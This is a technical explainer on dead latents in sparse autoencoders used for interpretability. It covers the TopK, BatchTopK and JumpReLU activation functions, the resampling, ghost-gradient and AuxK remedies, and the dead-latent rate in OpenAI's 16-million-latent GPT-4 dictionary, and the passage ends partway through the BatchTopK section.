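# Dead latents in TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders at scale

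## What dead latents are, how they are counted and why they stay dead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a long dictionary. Each latent has a direction in the larger network's activation space and ideally activates for one recognisable kind of input, such as Arabic text or a base64 string. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by their internal parts, turned to SAEs because single neurons seldom respond to only one kind of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

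Many latents never activate, and these are called dead latents. "Latent" here means only a dictionary entry. Much of the literature calls this a "feature", but also uses that word for whatever the larger network represents. A dead latent takes up memory and computation at every training step and adds nothing to the result. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures. They also cite a 34-million-latent dictionary at Anthropic in which only 12 million were alive. The rate varies between models and is hard to predict. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) applied one SAE configuration to many models. They found almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which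 predicts the structure of proteins and other biomolecules. They note that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts.

### The encoder, the decoder and the case for width

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, for instance the state of a language model's residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer) at one token. An SAE with $n$ latents computes

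$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction $w_i$, which detects latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $v_i$, which writes it into the reconstruction. The latent's pre-activation is $p_i$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero. All latents share the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back at the end. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, in some designs together with a penalty on the number or size of the nonzero entries in $z$. The average number of nonzero entries per input is called L0. All recipes share this basic structure but differ in small ways. For example, Gao and colleagues leave $b_{\text{enc}}$ out of their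 main TopK equation, and others use separate biases at the two ends.

An SAE's dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions, often many times more, because of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. This works tolerably well if only a few features are present at once, because their overlapping directions then seldom interfere. To separate the features, an SAE needs enough latents to represent all of them.

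How many latents there is room for is an empirical question, and experiments so far have not found a limit. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Wider dictionaries kept revealing more and rarer latents, and they concluded that they had not found everything in even a one-layer model. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that their measures of latent quality generally improved with width. Many of the latents that a wider dictionary adds are therefore for things that appear only once in a hundred thousand tokens, or once in ten million, which makes these latents hard to distinguish from dead ones.

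### Four activation functions

Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the rest alone:

$$\text{ReLU}(p_i) = \max(0,\, p_i).$$

ReLU does little to enforce sparsity, so Bricken and colleagues added an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty has a side effect in that it shrinks every activation, including the useful ones. The newer functions make the cut directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each input:

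$$\text{TopK}(p)_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } p_1,\dots,p_n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every input then gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is a dense legal clause or a token that carries almost no information. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened this by ranking all the pre-activations in a batch of $b$ inputs together:

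$$\text{BatchTopK}(p)^{(j)}_i = \begin{cases} p^{(j)}_i & \text{if it is among the } bk \text{ largest in the whole batch}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average stays at $k$, but in their GPT-2 experiments some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs at Google DeepMind, involves no ranking. It gives each latent its own positive threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts:

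$$\text{JumpReLU}(p_i) = p_i\,H(p_i - \theta_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through at full size.

A toy SAE with four latents shows the differences. Suppose inputs A and B produce the pre-activations in the top row of the table, $k = 2$, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Input A | Input B |
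|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, −0.2 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0 |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0 |

BatchTopK keeps four activations across the two inputs, three of them on input B. JumpReLU drops the 0.9 on input A and keeps the 0.3 because the two latents have different thresholds.

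With BatchTopK, the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, which is awkward at test time. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training. They take the smallest activation kept in each of several batches (1.1 in the toy batch) and average these minima. The SAE then runs as a JumpReLU SAE with that average as the threshold for every latent. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this procedure as a standard part of the method.

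Implementations also tend to apply a ReLU before the ranking. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so explicitly, so a negative pre-activation can never produce a nonzero latent value. Gao and colleagues also include a ReLU in their TopK code, but saw no difference in their training curves, because with a reasonable $k$ the largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

### Why silence lasts

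Latents 3 and 4 in the toy example are both silent under TopK on both inputs, and if A and B were the whole dataset both would be dead. To see why training would leave them that way, take the gradient of the squared error with respect to a latent's own weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -2\,g_i\,\bigl(v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\bigr)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

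Here $g_i$ is 1 if the latent is on for this input and 0 if it is off. When the latent is off, $g_i$ and $z_i$ are both zero, so both gradients are zero, even if the remaining error $x - \hat{x}$ is large and $v_i$ could reduce it. The gradient on the latent's encoder bias also contains the factor $g_i$, so it is zero too. Sparsity penalties don't help, because they can't lower an activation that is already zero. A latent that is off for every input therefore has frozen weights.

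JumpReLU adds a threshold parameter, but a latent whose pre-activations stay well below the threshold gets no gradient through it either. The true gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximation that is nonzero only when a pre-activation falls in a narrow window around the threshold (they set the window's width to 0.001).

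The toy example also shows two ways a latent can fail to activate. Latent 4 has a negative pre-activation on every input, so no activation function in the table would activate it. Simon and colleagues call this dead-by-ReLU, and the JumpReLU counterpart is a latent whose pre-activation never exceeds its threshold. Latent 3 has a positive pre-activation on both inputs and would be active under ReLU, but two other latents rank above it every time, which Simon and colleagues call dead-by-TopK. BatchTopK activates latent 3 on input B because input A leaves some places unfilled, though nothing guarantees that this will happen in a real dictionary.

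Dead-by-TopK and dead-by-ReLU latents can revive in different ways. A dead-by-TopK latent may revive without any change to its own weights, when live latents ranked above it activate less strongly and it enters the top $k$. Fewer or weaker competing latents do not help a dead-by-ReLU latent. Its own weights cannot change, so it can revive only through the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, which still receives gradient through the live latents and shifts every pre-activation in the dictionary when it changes.

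Random initial weights can give a latent a negative pre-activation on all the data, so that it is dead before training starts. Other latents die during training. In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggested that in ReLU autoencoders the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. Until a latent's decoder direction is useful, each firing produces a gradient that lowers its activation. Once the latent stops firing, it receives no gradient that could raise its activation again. Bricken and colleagues had earlier listed conditions that seemed to produce more dead latents, including a high learning rate, a small batch and repetitive data, though they did not run careful ablations.

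### Resampling and ghost gradients

The first widely known remedy for dead latents was to re-initialise them during training, which Bricken and colleagues called resampling. They did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each time, they identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs. For each dead latent, they drew one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favoured badly reconstructed inputs. They scaled the chosen input to unit length and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the encoder vector the same direction but a fifth of the average length of the live encoder vectors, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first. They also set the latent's encoder bias to zero and reset the optimiser state for the replaced weights. Resampling worked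 better than leaving the latents dead or re-initialising them at random, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if they did it too often.

Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton described in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, replace occasional resampling with a training signal at every step. At each step the SAE runs a second time with only the dead latents, and with an exponential in place of ReLU. The method scales the output of this second pass to half the length of the current reconstruction error, measures how far it is from that error, rescales the mismatch to the size of the ordinary loss and adds it to the total. The exponential is positive with a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Jermyn and Templeton ended up with very few dead latents, often none. The method roughly doubled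 the compute, which they thought worthwhile because very large SAEs could have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

In February Anthropic reported that ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. By March, according to Anthropic, other changes and bug fixes had superseded several of its earlier interventions. In April it dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training without them. The new recipe used a different sparsity penalty and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, among other changes. The team had not ablated every decision, so we can't tell from the update which ones kept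 the latents alive.

OpenAI's AuxK, an auxiliary loss descended from ghost gradients, trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the leftover error. Most TopK and BatchTopK recipes now include it. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports about 0% dead latents in SAEs trained with the auxiliary loss on the language model Qwen3-8B. When the loss was removed, the standard design had 61%, 83% and 78% dead latents at the three layers tested after 50 million tokens. Anthropic's April recipe and Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs had no auxiliary loss, so the paper's claim that all major public recipes known to its authors include one or an equivalent is too broad.

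AuxK usually passes the dead latents through a ReLU, whereas ghost gradients used an exponential. With the ReLU, a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes zero to the auxiliary reconstruction and gets zero gradient from it, so the loss provides a gradient to dead-by-TopK latents but not to dead-by-ReLU ones. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports this problem in SAEs for vision-language models, where many inactive latents had negative pre-activations, and addresses it with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of a negative value through. In a synthetic test with latents that stayed negative throughout, the ordinary ReLU gave exactly zero gradient and the leaky ReLU gave a nonzero one. The test does not measure how many latents the leaky ReLU would revive in a full training run.

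### What counts as dead

Strictly, a dead latent is one that no input would ever activate. Nobody can test every input, so researchers count latents that don't activate over a finite amount of data, and the amounts they use differ by a factor of a thousand.

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Anthropic's threshold was 12,500 training steps in its 2023 resampling rule (about 102 million activation vectors at a batch size of 8,192), 2 million tokens in January 2024 and 10 million in April 2024. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses the 10-million-token rule for SAEs of 16,384 latents, and finds at most 3 dead in any run at the recorded checkpoints. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead set a limit on frequency, counting a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, measured over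 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 10.2 million in all). Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples, though their running count during training uses 256,000. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data with known structure, uses 1 million samples. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on medical text retrieval, sets no fixed number and counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries.

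The calculations from here on are this reference's own, and they treat firings as independent from one input to the next. If a latent fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the chance that it doesn't fire on any of $N$ inputs is $(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$. A latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens therefore has a probability of $e^{-1}$, about 37%, of not firing in a 10-million-token window.

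| Window (inputs) | Chance of missing a latent that fires once per million | Chance of missing one that fires once per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 million | 37% | 90% |
| 2 million | 14% | 82% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 102 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Real text probably makes this problem worse, because a latent for Hebrew will fire many times in one document and then not at all for a long while. A window of 10 million tokens therefore contains far fewer than 10 million independent chances to fire. On a literal reading of Google DeepMind's rule, a latent that fired once in the sample of 10.2 million tokens still counts as dead, because its rate is just below one in 10 million (unless excluding special tokens, such as padding, brought the sample under 10 million).

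Width affects the number of latents counted as dead more than any of this. With $k$ latents on per input, $N$ inputs produce $kN$ firings, so each of the $n$ latents fires $kN/n$ times on average. At $k = 32$ and a window of 10 million tokens, that is about 9,800 times for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and about 19 times for one of 16.8 million, the size of OpenAI's largest. A latent in the small dictionary will probably fire at least once in the window unless it is thousands of times rarer than average. In the large one, a latent ten times rarer than average has an expected 1.9 firings and a 15% chance of none.

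A fixed window therefore becomes a stricter test as dictionaries grow. Giving the average latent in the large dictionary the same 9,800 firings would take a window of about 5.1 billion tokens, an eighth of the 40 billion on which OpenAI trained it. With 32 latents per token, a window of 100,000 tokens allows at most 3.2 million firings, so at least 81% of 16.8 million latents would look dead however good the SAE was. That window is long enough for Simon and colleagues, whose standard dictionary has 8,192 latents with $k = 64$. Their average latent fires about 780 times in it, and they checked that their dead rates level off by around 100,000 examples. But their dead percentages and OpenAI's do not measure the same thing.

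The same formula is a reason for caution when comparing dead counts across $k$. In *Explanations that Transfer*, an SAE with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings had 29% dead at $k = 64$, 14% at 128 and 4% at 256. A larger $k$ gives each latent more chances to be selected, so fewer should die from being outcompeted. It also makes a rarely active latent more likely to fire during the count, and the dead count alone cannot separate the two effects.

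The window also affects training. Gao and colleagues apply AuxK to latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, and they remark that a rate of one in 10 million is therefore "in some sense the minimum density" of a latent in their dictionaries. A latent that detects a real but very rare feature will eventually go 10 million tokens without firing. The auxiliary loss then starts to train it on reconstruction errors from quite different inputs, and may well overwrite what it had learned.

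It is less clear how many rare latents are worth protecting. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was as low as 15, despite an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but far less often than the window required. *SynthSAEBench* interprets them as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions, rather than as good latents that happened to be rare. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a similar cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in 10 million, and they could interpret almost none of them. Such a latent fires about ten times in Anthropic's window of 102 million activations, so it counts as alive. The longer window avoids wrongly classing rare latents as dead, but it also classes many useless ones as alive.

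## OpenAI's 16-million-latent TopK dictionary on GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team described a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with about 65% in the 34-million-latent dictionary that Anthropic had published shortly before. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

If 16 million means 2²⁴, the 7 per cent of latents that were dead come to about 1.17 million, nine times the size of the 131,072-latent dictionaries in some of the paper's own comparisons. The abstract's phrase "few dead latents" is fair, but summaries can easily turn it into "near zero". The appendix reports that AuxK eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training, which is hard to reconcile with the 7 per cent in the largest run. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*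 (2024), reports finding 16 million features in GPT-4 and doesn't mention the dead ones.

The team took activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not one specialised for predicting the next token. They used contexts of 64 tokens, centred each activation vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates, and scaled it to unit length. Most of their experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens. At that batch size, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps, and a latent counts as dead after 77 steps without activating.

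### How AuxK works

During training, the SAE keeps a count for each latent of the tokens since it last activated. When the count passes 10 million, the latent joins the dead set. For each input, the SAE first runs as usual and leaves a reconstruction error

$$e = x - \hat{x}.$$

AuxK then ranks the dead latents by their pre-activations on that input and takes the top $k_{\text{aux}}$ of them, typically 512. Gao and colleagues choose a power of two close to half the number of dimensions in the activation vector. If $D$ is the set of chosen latents, their decoder directions produce an estimate of the error,

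$$\hat{e} = \sum_{j \in D} \text{ReLU}(p_j)\, v_j,$$

and the auxiliary loss measures how far off this estimate is:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. The team normalised the auxiliary error token by token because the size of the leftover error changes over training.

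For a chosen latent with a positive pre-activation, the gradients of the auxiliary loss are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial w_j} = -2\,\bigl(v_j \cdot (e - \hat{e})\bigr)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial v_j} = -2\,p_j\,(e - \hat{e}).$$

They have the same form as the ordinary SAE gradients, but with the leftover error as the reconstruction target instead of the input. The dead latents therefore act as a second, smaller SAE that learns what the live ones have missed. If a dead latent's decoder direction already points partly along the leftover error, the update raises its pre-activation on similar inputs and turns its decoder direction further towards the error. Its pre-activation may eventually exceed that of a live latent. It then enters the top $k$, its count resets to zero and it trains on the main loss. It receives no more AuxK gradients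 unless it goes another 10 million tokens without activating.

All this adds about 10% to the compute needed for training, whereas ghost gradients roughly doubled it. The increase is small because every step is sparse except the encoder's forward pass, which computes a pre-activation for every latent in the dictionary. AuxK reuses those pre-activations, and decoding a few hundred extra latents takes little compute. At large scale the auxiliary loss very occasionally came out as NaN (not a number), and the team set it to zero when this happened to keep the run from collapsing.

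### Which dead latents get a gradient

AuxK gives a gradient to latents that miss the top $k$, but not to those whose pre-activations are always negative. In the toy dictionary from the previous section, latents 3 and 4 had pre-activations of 0.3 and −0.5 on input A. With $k_{\text{aux}} = 2$, AuxK selects both, but only latent 3 contributes to the estimate (as $0.3\,v_3$) and gets a gradient. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK fails for this reason on activations with a very large mean.

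A dead latent with a positive pre-activation may still get no gradient, because dead latents compete with one another for the $k_{\text{aux}}$ places. The 16-million-latent dictionary should have had plenty of places. With 512 per token, a batch of 131,072 tokens offers about 67 million, an average of 57 for each of the 1.17 million dead latents at every step. But nothing ensures that the places are spread evenly, and a latent that always ranks below 512 other dead ones gets no gradient, however much error remains.

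AuxK also does not apply to latents that activate too rarely but have not yet died. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a similar loss for these latents.

The auxiliary loss can also affect latents outside the chosen set, through the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* describes an implementation in which the direct auxiliary gradients reach only the chosen latents and $b_{\text{pre}}$. Changes to the bias could in principle revive latents with negative pre-activations, but Simon and colleagues did not see the bias learn noticeably faster when they added AuxK, so this effect is probably small.

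### Initialisation and optimiser settings

The initial value of $b_{\text{pre}}$ probably kept OpenAI's dictionary from starting with many latents that were negative on every input, for which AuxK could have done little. Gao and colleagues set it to the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sampled points, which resembles the mean but is less sensitive to extreme values. The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ first, so it works on activations spread around zero, and a random direction will then have a positive pre-activation on roughly half of them. The team also subtracted each vector's own average, but this does not have the same effect because it leaves in place any pattern that all the vectors share. Bricken and colleagues had used the same initialisation of $b_{\text{pre}}$ in 2023. As Simon and colleagues point out, OpenAI's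 paper has no ablation of this initialisation, so its contribution to the 7% is unknown.

The paper tests tied initialisation, in which each latent's decoder direction starts as a random unit vector and its encoder direction starts parallel to it. The two directions can diverge during training. Anthropic independently arrived at the same method in April 2024.

A short calculation suggests why it might help. Suppose latent $i$ is the only one active on an input, and write $c = x - b_{\text{pre}}$. The ordinary gradient raises the latent's activation when $v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ is positive and lowers it when that number is negative. With tied initialisation the encoder direction is $w_i = s\,v_i$ for some scale $s$. The latent's activation is then $s\,(v_i \cdot c)$, and

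$$v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) = v_i \cdot c - s\,(v_i \cdot c) = (1 - s)\,(v_i \cdot c).$$

An active latent has a positive $v_i \cdot c$, so as long as $s$ is below 1, its first updates strengthen it. If the encoder and decoder directions are independent, $v_i \cdot c$ is about as likely to be negative as positive when the latent activates. Around half of its early activations then make the reconstruction worse, and the gradient pushes the latent towards inactivity. Anthropic had described much the same process in ReLU autoencoders. Real SAEs have many latents active at once, so this argument is only an intuition.

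Gao and colleagues found that tied initialisation substantially reduced the reconstruction error of a dictionary with about 131,000 latents on GPT-2 small. They also scaled the encoder at the start so that the reconstructions had the same length as the inputs. This made no difference with tied initialisation and was slightly harmful without it.

Another setting concerns Adam, the optimiser, which updates each parameter by

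$$\Delta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{u} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $u$ is a running average of its square and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the update unchanged. But SAE gradients, averaged over a large batch, can be so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator and the updates shrink. The team therefore used $\varepsilon = 6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments, a sixteenth of the common default of $10^{-8}$, and went lower still for some of the largest runs.

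They did not measure how this affects the number of dead latents, though it should matter most for latents that rarely activate. A latent that activates once in a million tokens is active in about one batch in eight, and averaging over the batch divides that token's gradient by 131,072. Dead latents have even smaller gradients, because all their training signal comes through AuxK, which has a weight of $\alpha = 1/32$. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, Adam cancels that weight for a dead latent's own parameters, which may partly explain why training was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

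The learning rate seems to matter too, although the evidence is anecdotal. Gao and colleagues noticed fewer dead latents at lower learning rates, and the number also fell when they gradually reduced the learning rate of an already trained SAE. Bricken and colleagues had also suspected that high learning rates cause dead latents. OpenAI's standard recipe kept the rate constant because none of the decay schedules consistently shortened the time to convergence. It is unclear whether a decay phase at the end would have reduced the 7% share of dead latents.

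### The ablation on GPT-2 small

The main test of AuxK and tied initialisation used dictionaries of 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with $k = 32$. Without either method, up to 90% of the latents were dead. With one or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell as training continued. Gao and colleagues attribute the reduction mostly to the combination of the two. The paper plots dead latents over training for each condition, but its text gives no percentage from this experiment other than the 90%. The experiment therefore shows that the combination works, but is weaker evidence of how much each method contributes.

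The length of the test window does not explain the 90% dead rate. At $k = 32$, a window of 10 million tokens contains 320 million activations, or about 153 for each of the 2 million latents. If the SAE had used its latents even roughly evenly, almost none would have looked dead. Instead, about 210,000 live latents accounted for all the activations, averaging about 1,500 each.

GPT-2's activations don't seem to be unusually difficult either. Simon and colleagues had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 with a dictionary of 8,192 latents and $k = 64$. The average latent in that dictionary activates 512 times as often as the average latent in OpenAI's, which has many more latents and activates half as many per token. The two experiments differ in other ways, but width and sparsity are the most likely explanation for most of the difference in dead latents.

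The early spike may occur because TopK selection reinforces itself. At the start, TopK mostly selects the latents that happen to lie closest to common directions in the data, and only selected latents get gradients. As these latents improve, their activations exceed the others' by larger margins, and the others stop being selected. AuxK doesn't act on a latent until it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, so any revival through AuxK is delayed. The number of dead latents later fell with tied initialisation alone, which suggests that some latents can revive without AuxK.

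Later experiments help to separate the effects of tied initialisation and AuxK. *Size Doesn't Matter* used tied initialisation in every run, but 61–83% of latents still died on Qwen3-8B without AuxK, so tied initialisation was not enough, at least on that model. The runs with AuxK had about 0% dead latents, but AuxK may not explain the whole difference. Those runs also had four times as many latents and trained on 500 million tokens instead of 50 million, and a longer run gives dead latents more time to revive.

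*Explanations that Transfer* gives a cleaner comparison at a much smaller scale, using SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings. Adding an auxiliary loss of this kind reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$, and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$. These averages over three training runs have wide margins of error, but even the upper end of the first (38 ± 116) is under 2% of the dictionary. AuxK can clearly reduce the number of dead latents by a large factor, but the revived latents aren't necessarily useful. In TopK dictionaries on Llama's attention outputs, they added little.

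### Whether TopK itself kept the latents alive

The paper's ablation and its comparison with other activation functions both suggest that TopK, the most prominent change in OpenAI's recipe, was not responsible for the low dead rate. In the ablation, the dictionaries with up to 90% dead latents also used TopK.

Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, Gated SAEs and ProLU SAEs as baselines. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. ProLU, like JumpReLU, sets everything below a positive threshold to zero, and the two differ mainly in how they approximate the threshold's gradient. On GPT-2 small, they trained the baselines for 38 to 51 billion tokens and resampled dead latents four times. On GPT-4, they replaced resampling with a gradual warm-up of the L1 penalty over 5% of training, and changed the penalty to account for the length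 of each decoder direction, as Anthropic had done. The baselines generally had few dead latents, "similar or less than our TopK models".

So an SAE can have a low dead rate without TopK and a very high one with it. The results fit better with the view that all of these activation functions need some measure against dead latents, and that several such measures work. The initialisation may be one of the things the successful runs had in common. The paper exempts the baselines only from the rule about the encoder's scale, which implies that they also started with parallel encoder and decoder directions and with $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median.

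However, the paper can't show which activation function would do best under equal treatment, because each came with its own remedy for dead latents. It reports no ReLU SAE with AuxK and no TopK SAE with resampling. Its fixed-size comparisons of the functions also use only 32,768 or 131,072 latents. Resampling might work less well in a 16-million-latent dictionary, which is more than a hundred times wider and where each latent activates much less often.

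TopK's demonstrated advantages are in reconstruction and sparsity control, not in preventing dead latents. At 32,768 latents, it reconstructed GPT-4's activations better than ReLU and ProLU at the same sparsity and about as well as Gated SAEs, and its lead over ReLU grew with width. It also lets researchers set L0 directly and removes the L1 penalty, which may keep some latents alive if Anthropic was right that the penalty makes them go silent early in training. But TopK also creates the competition that leaves latents with positive pre-activations dead, and the 90% figure shows how severe that can be.

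### What an unfinished run means for the 7%

Gao and colleagues distinguish between training to the lowest error for a given amount of compute and training to convergence, where the error has practically stopped falling. They wanted to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence but did not have the compute, so the 7% describes the dictionary when training ended, before it had converged.

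More training might well have lowered the number of dead latents. In the GPT-2 ablation, that number generally kept falling after the early spike. The large dictionary also seems to have developed slowly. When the team tested whether single latents matched known categories, such as the language or sentiment of a text, they found that such latents began to develop only after around 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run. However, the team defined convergence by reconstruction error, and the number of dead latents may not settle at the same time. As live latents become more specific, some will activate less often and may go 10 million tokens without activating, which would count them as dead. Throughout training, some latents probably revive while others die.

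Larger dictionaries converge after fewer training tokens per latent. The number of tokens needed to converge rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small, where $n$ is the number of latents. By the GPT-4 trend, a dictionary with 128 times as many latents needs only about 23 times as many tokens, or less than a fifth as many per latent. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens per latent would approach zero. A dead rate measured at one width is therefore a poor guide to much larger ones. This limits what can be inferred from the 7% dead rate, since OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

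Some of the 1.17 million latents may have been rare rather than dead. In the dictionaries whose activation rates the team examined, the logarithm of the rate was roughly normally distributed across latents, without the separate cluster of very rare latents that Bricken and colleagues had seen. A distribution of this shape always has a tail of latents that activate too rarely to appear reliably in a fixed window, and the size of that tail depends on $k$ and on the spread of the rates. Suppose the typical latent's rate differs from the median by a factor of about four (a standard deviation of 1.35 in the natural logarithm). With 16.8 million latents and $k = 32$, about 7% of them would then miss a 10-million-token window by chance, even if none were permanently dead. At $k = 256$ the share would be only about 0.3%. The match with the observed 7% at $k = 32$ partly reflects a convenient choice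 of spread, and AuxK alters the tail by retraining latents that fall into it. Still, the 1.17 million could be mostly dead latents, mostly rare ones or a mixture, and distinguishing these possibilities would require a much longer test window.

The paper's scaling law can be used to estimate how much dead latents increase reconstruction error. For GPT-4, it splits the normalised MSE (the squared error relative to always predicting the mean activation) into a part that shrinks with the number of latents, $n$, and a part that does not. At $k = 32$, the shrinking part is proportional to about $n^{-0.16}$. Extrapolated to 16.8 million latents, the shrinking part is about 0.10 and the other about 0.20. If a dictionary with 7% dead latents performs like a fully live one that is 7% smaller, its total error is only about 0.4% higher, compared with about 15% higher if 90% are dead. These figures assume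 converged training, which the large run did not reach, but they suggest that OpenAI's recipe had removed most of the reconstruction error that dead latents cause. Other errors were much larger, and when the team passed GPT-4's activations through the dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

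## BatchTopK dictionaries and the SAEBench comparison suite

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations for each input, so a latent with a positive pre-activation can stay dead because stronger latents always outrank it. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, selects the largest activations across a whole batch instead. This changes which latents are active but doesn't necessarily leave fewer of them dead. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later trained BatchTopK and six other designs on identical data, as part of a public suite of more than 200 SAEs.

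### What pooling the places changes

For a dictionary of five latents, $k = 2$ and a batch of three inputs, TopK keeps the two largest activations for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the six largest across the batch.

| | Pre-activations of latents 1 to 5 | Active under TopK | Active under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Input B | 2.4, 1.9, 1.7, 0.2, −0.6 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
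| Input C | 1.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, −0.1 | 1, 4 | 1 |

Latent 3 is never among the top two latents for an input, so TopK leaves it silent. Its value of 2.1 on input A is the fourth-largest in the batch, so BatchTopK activates it there, and it starts to receive gradient from the reconstruction loss. In exchange, BatchTopK drops latent 4 on input C, where TopK activated it at only 0.7. Latent 4 has no larger value on any other input, so it is now silent on the whole batch. Both rules leave three latents active and two silent.

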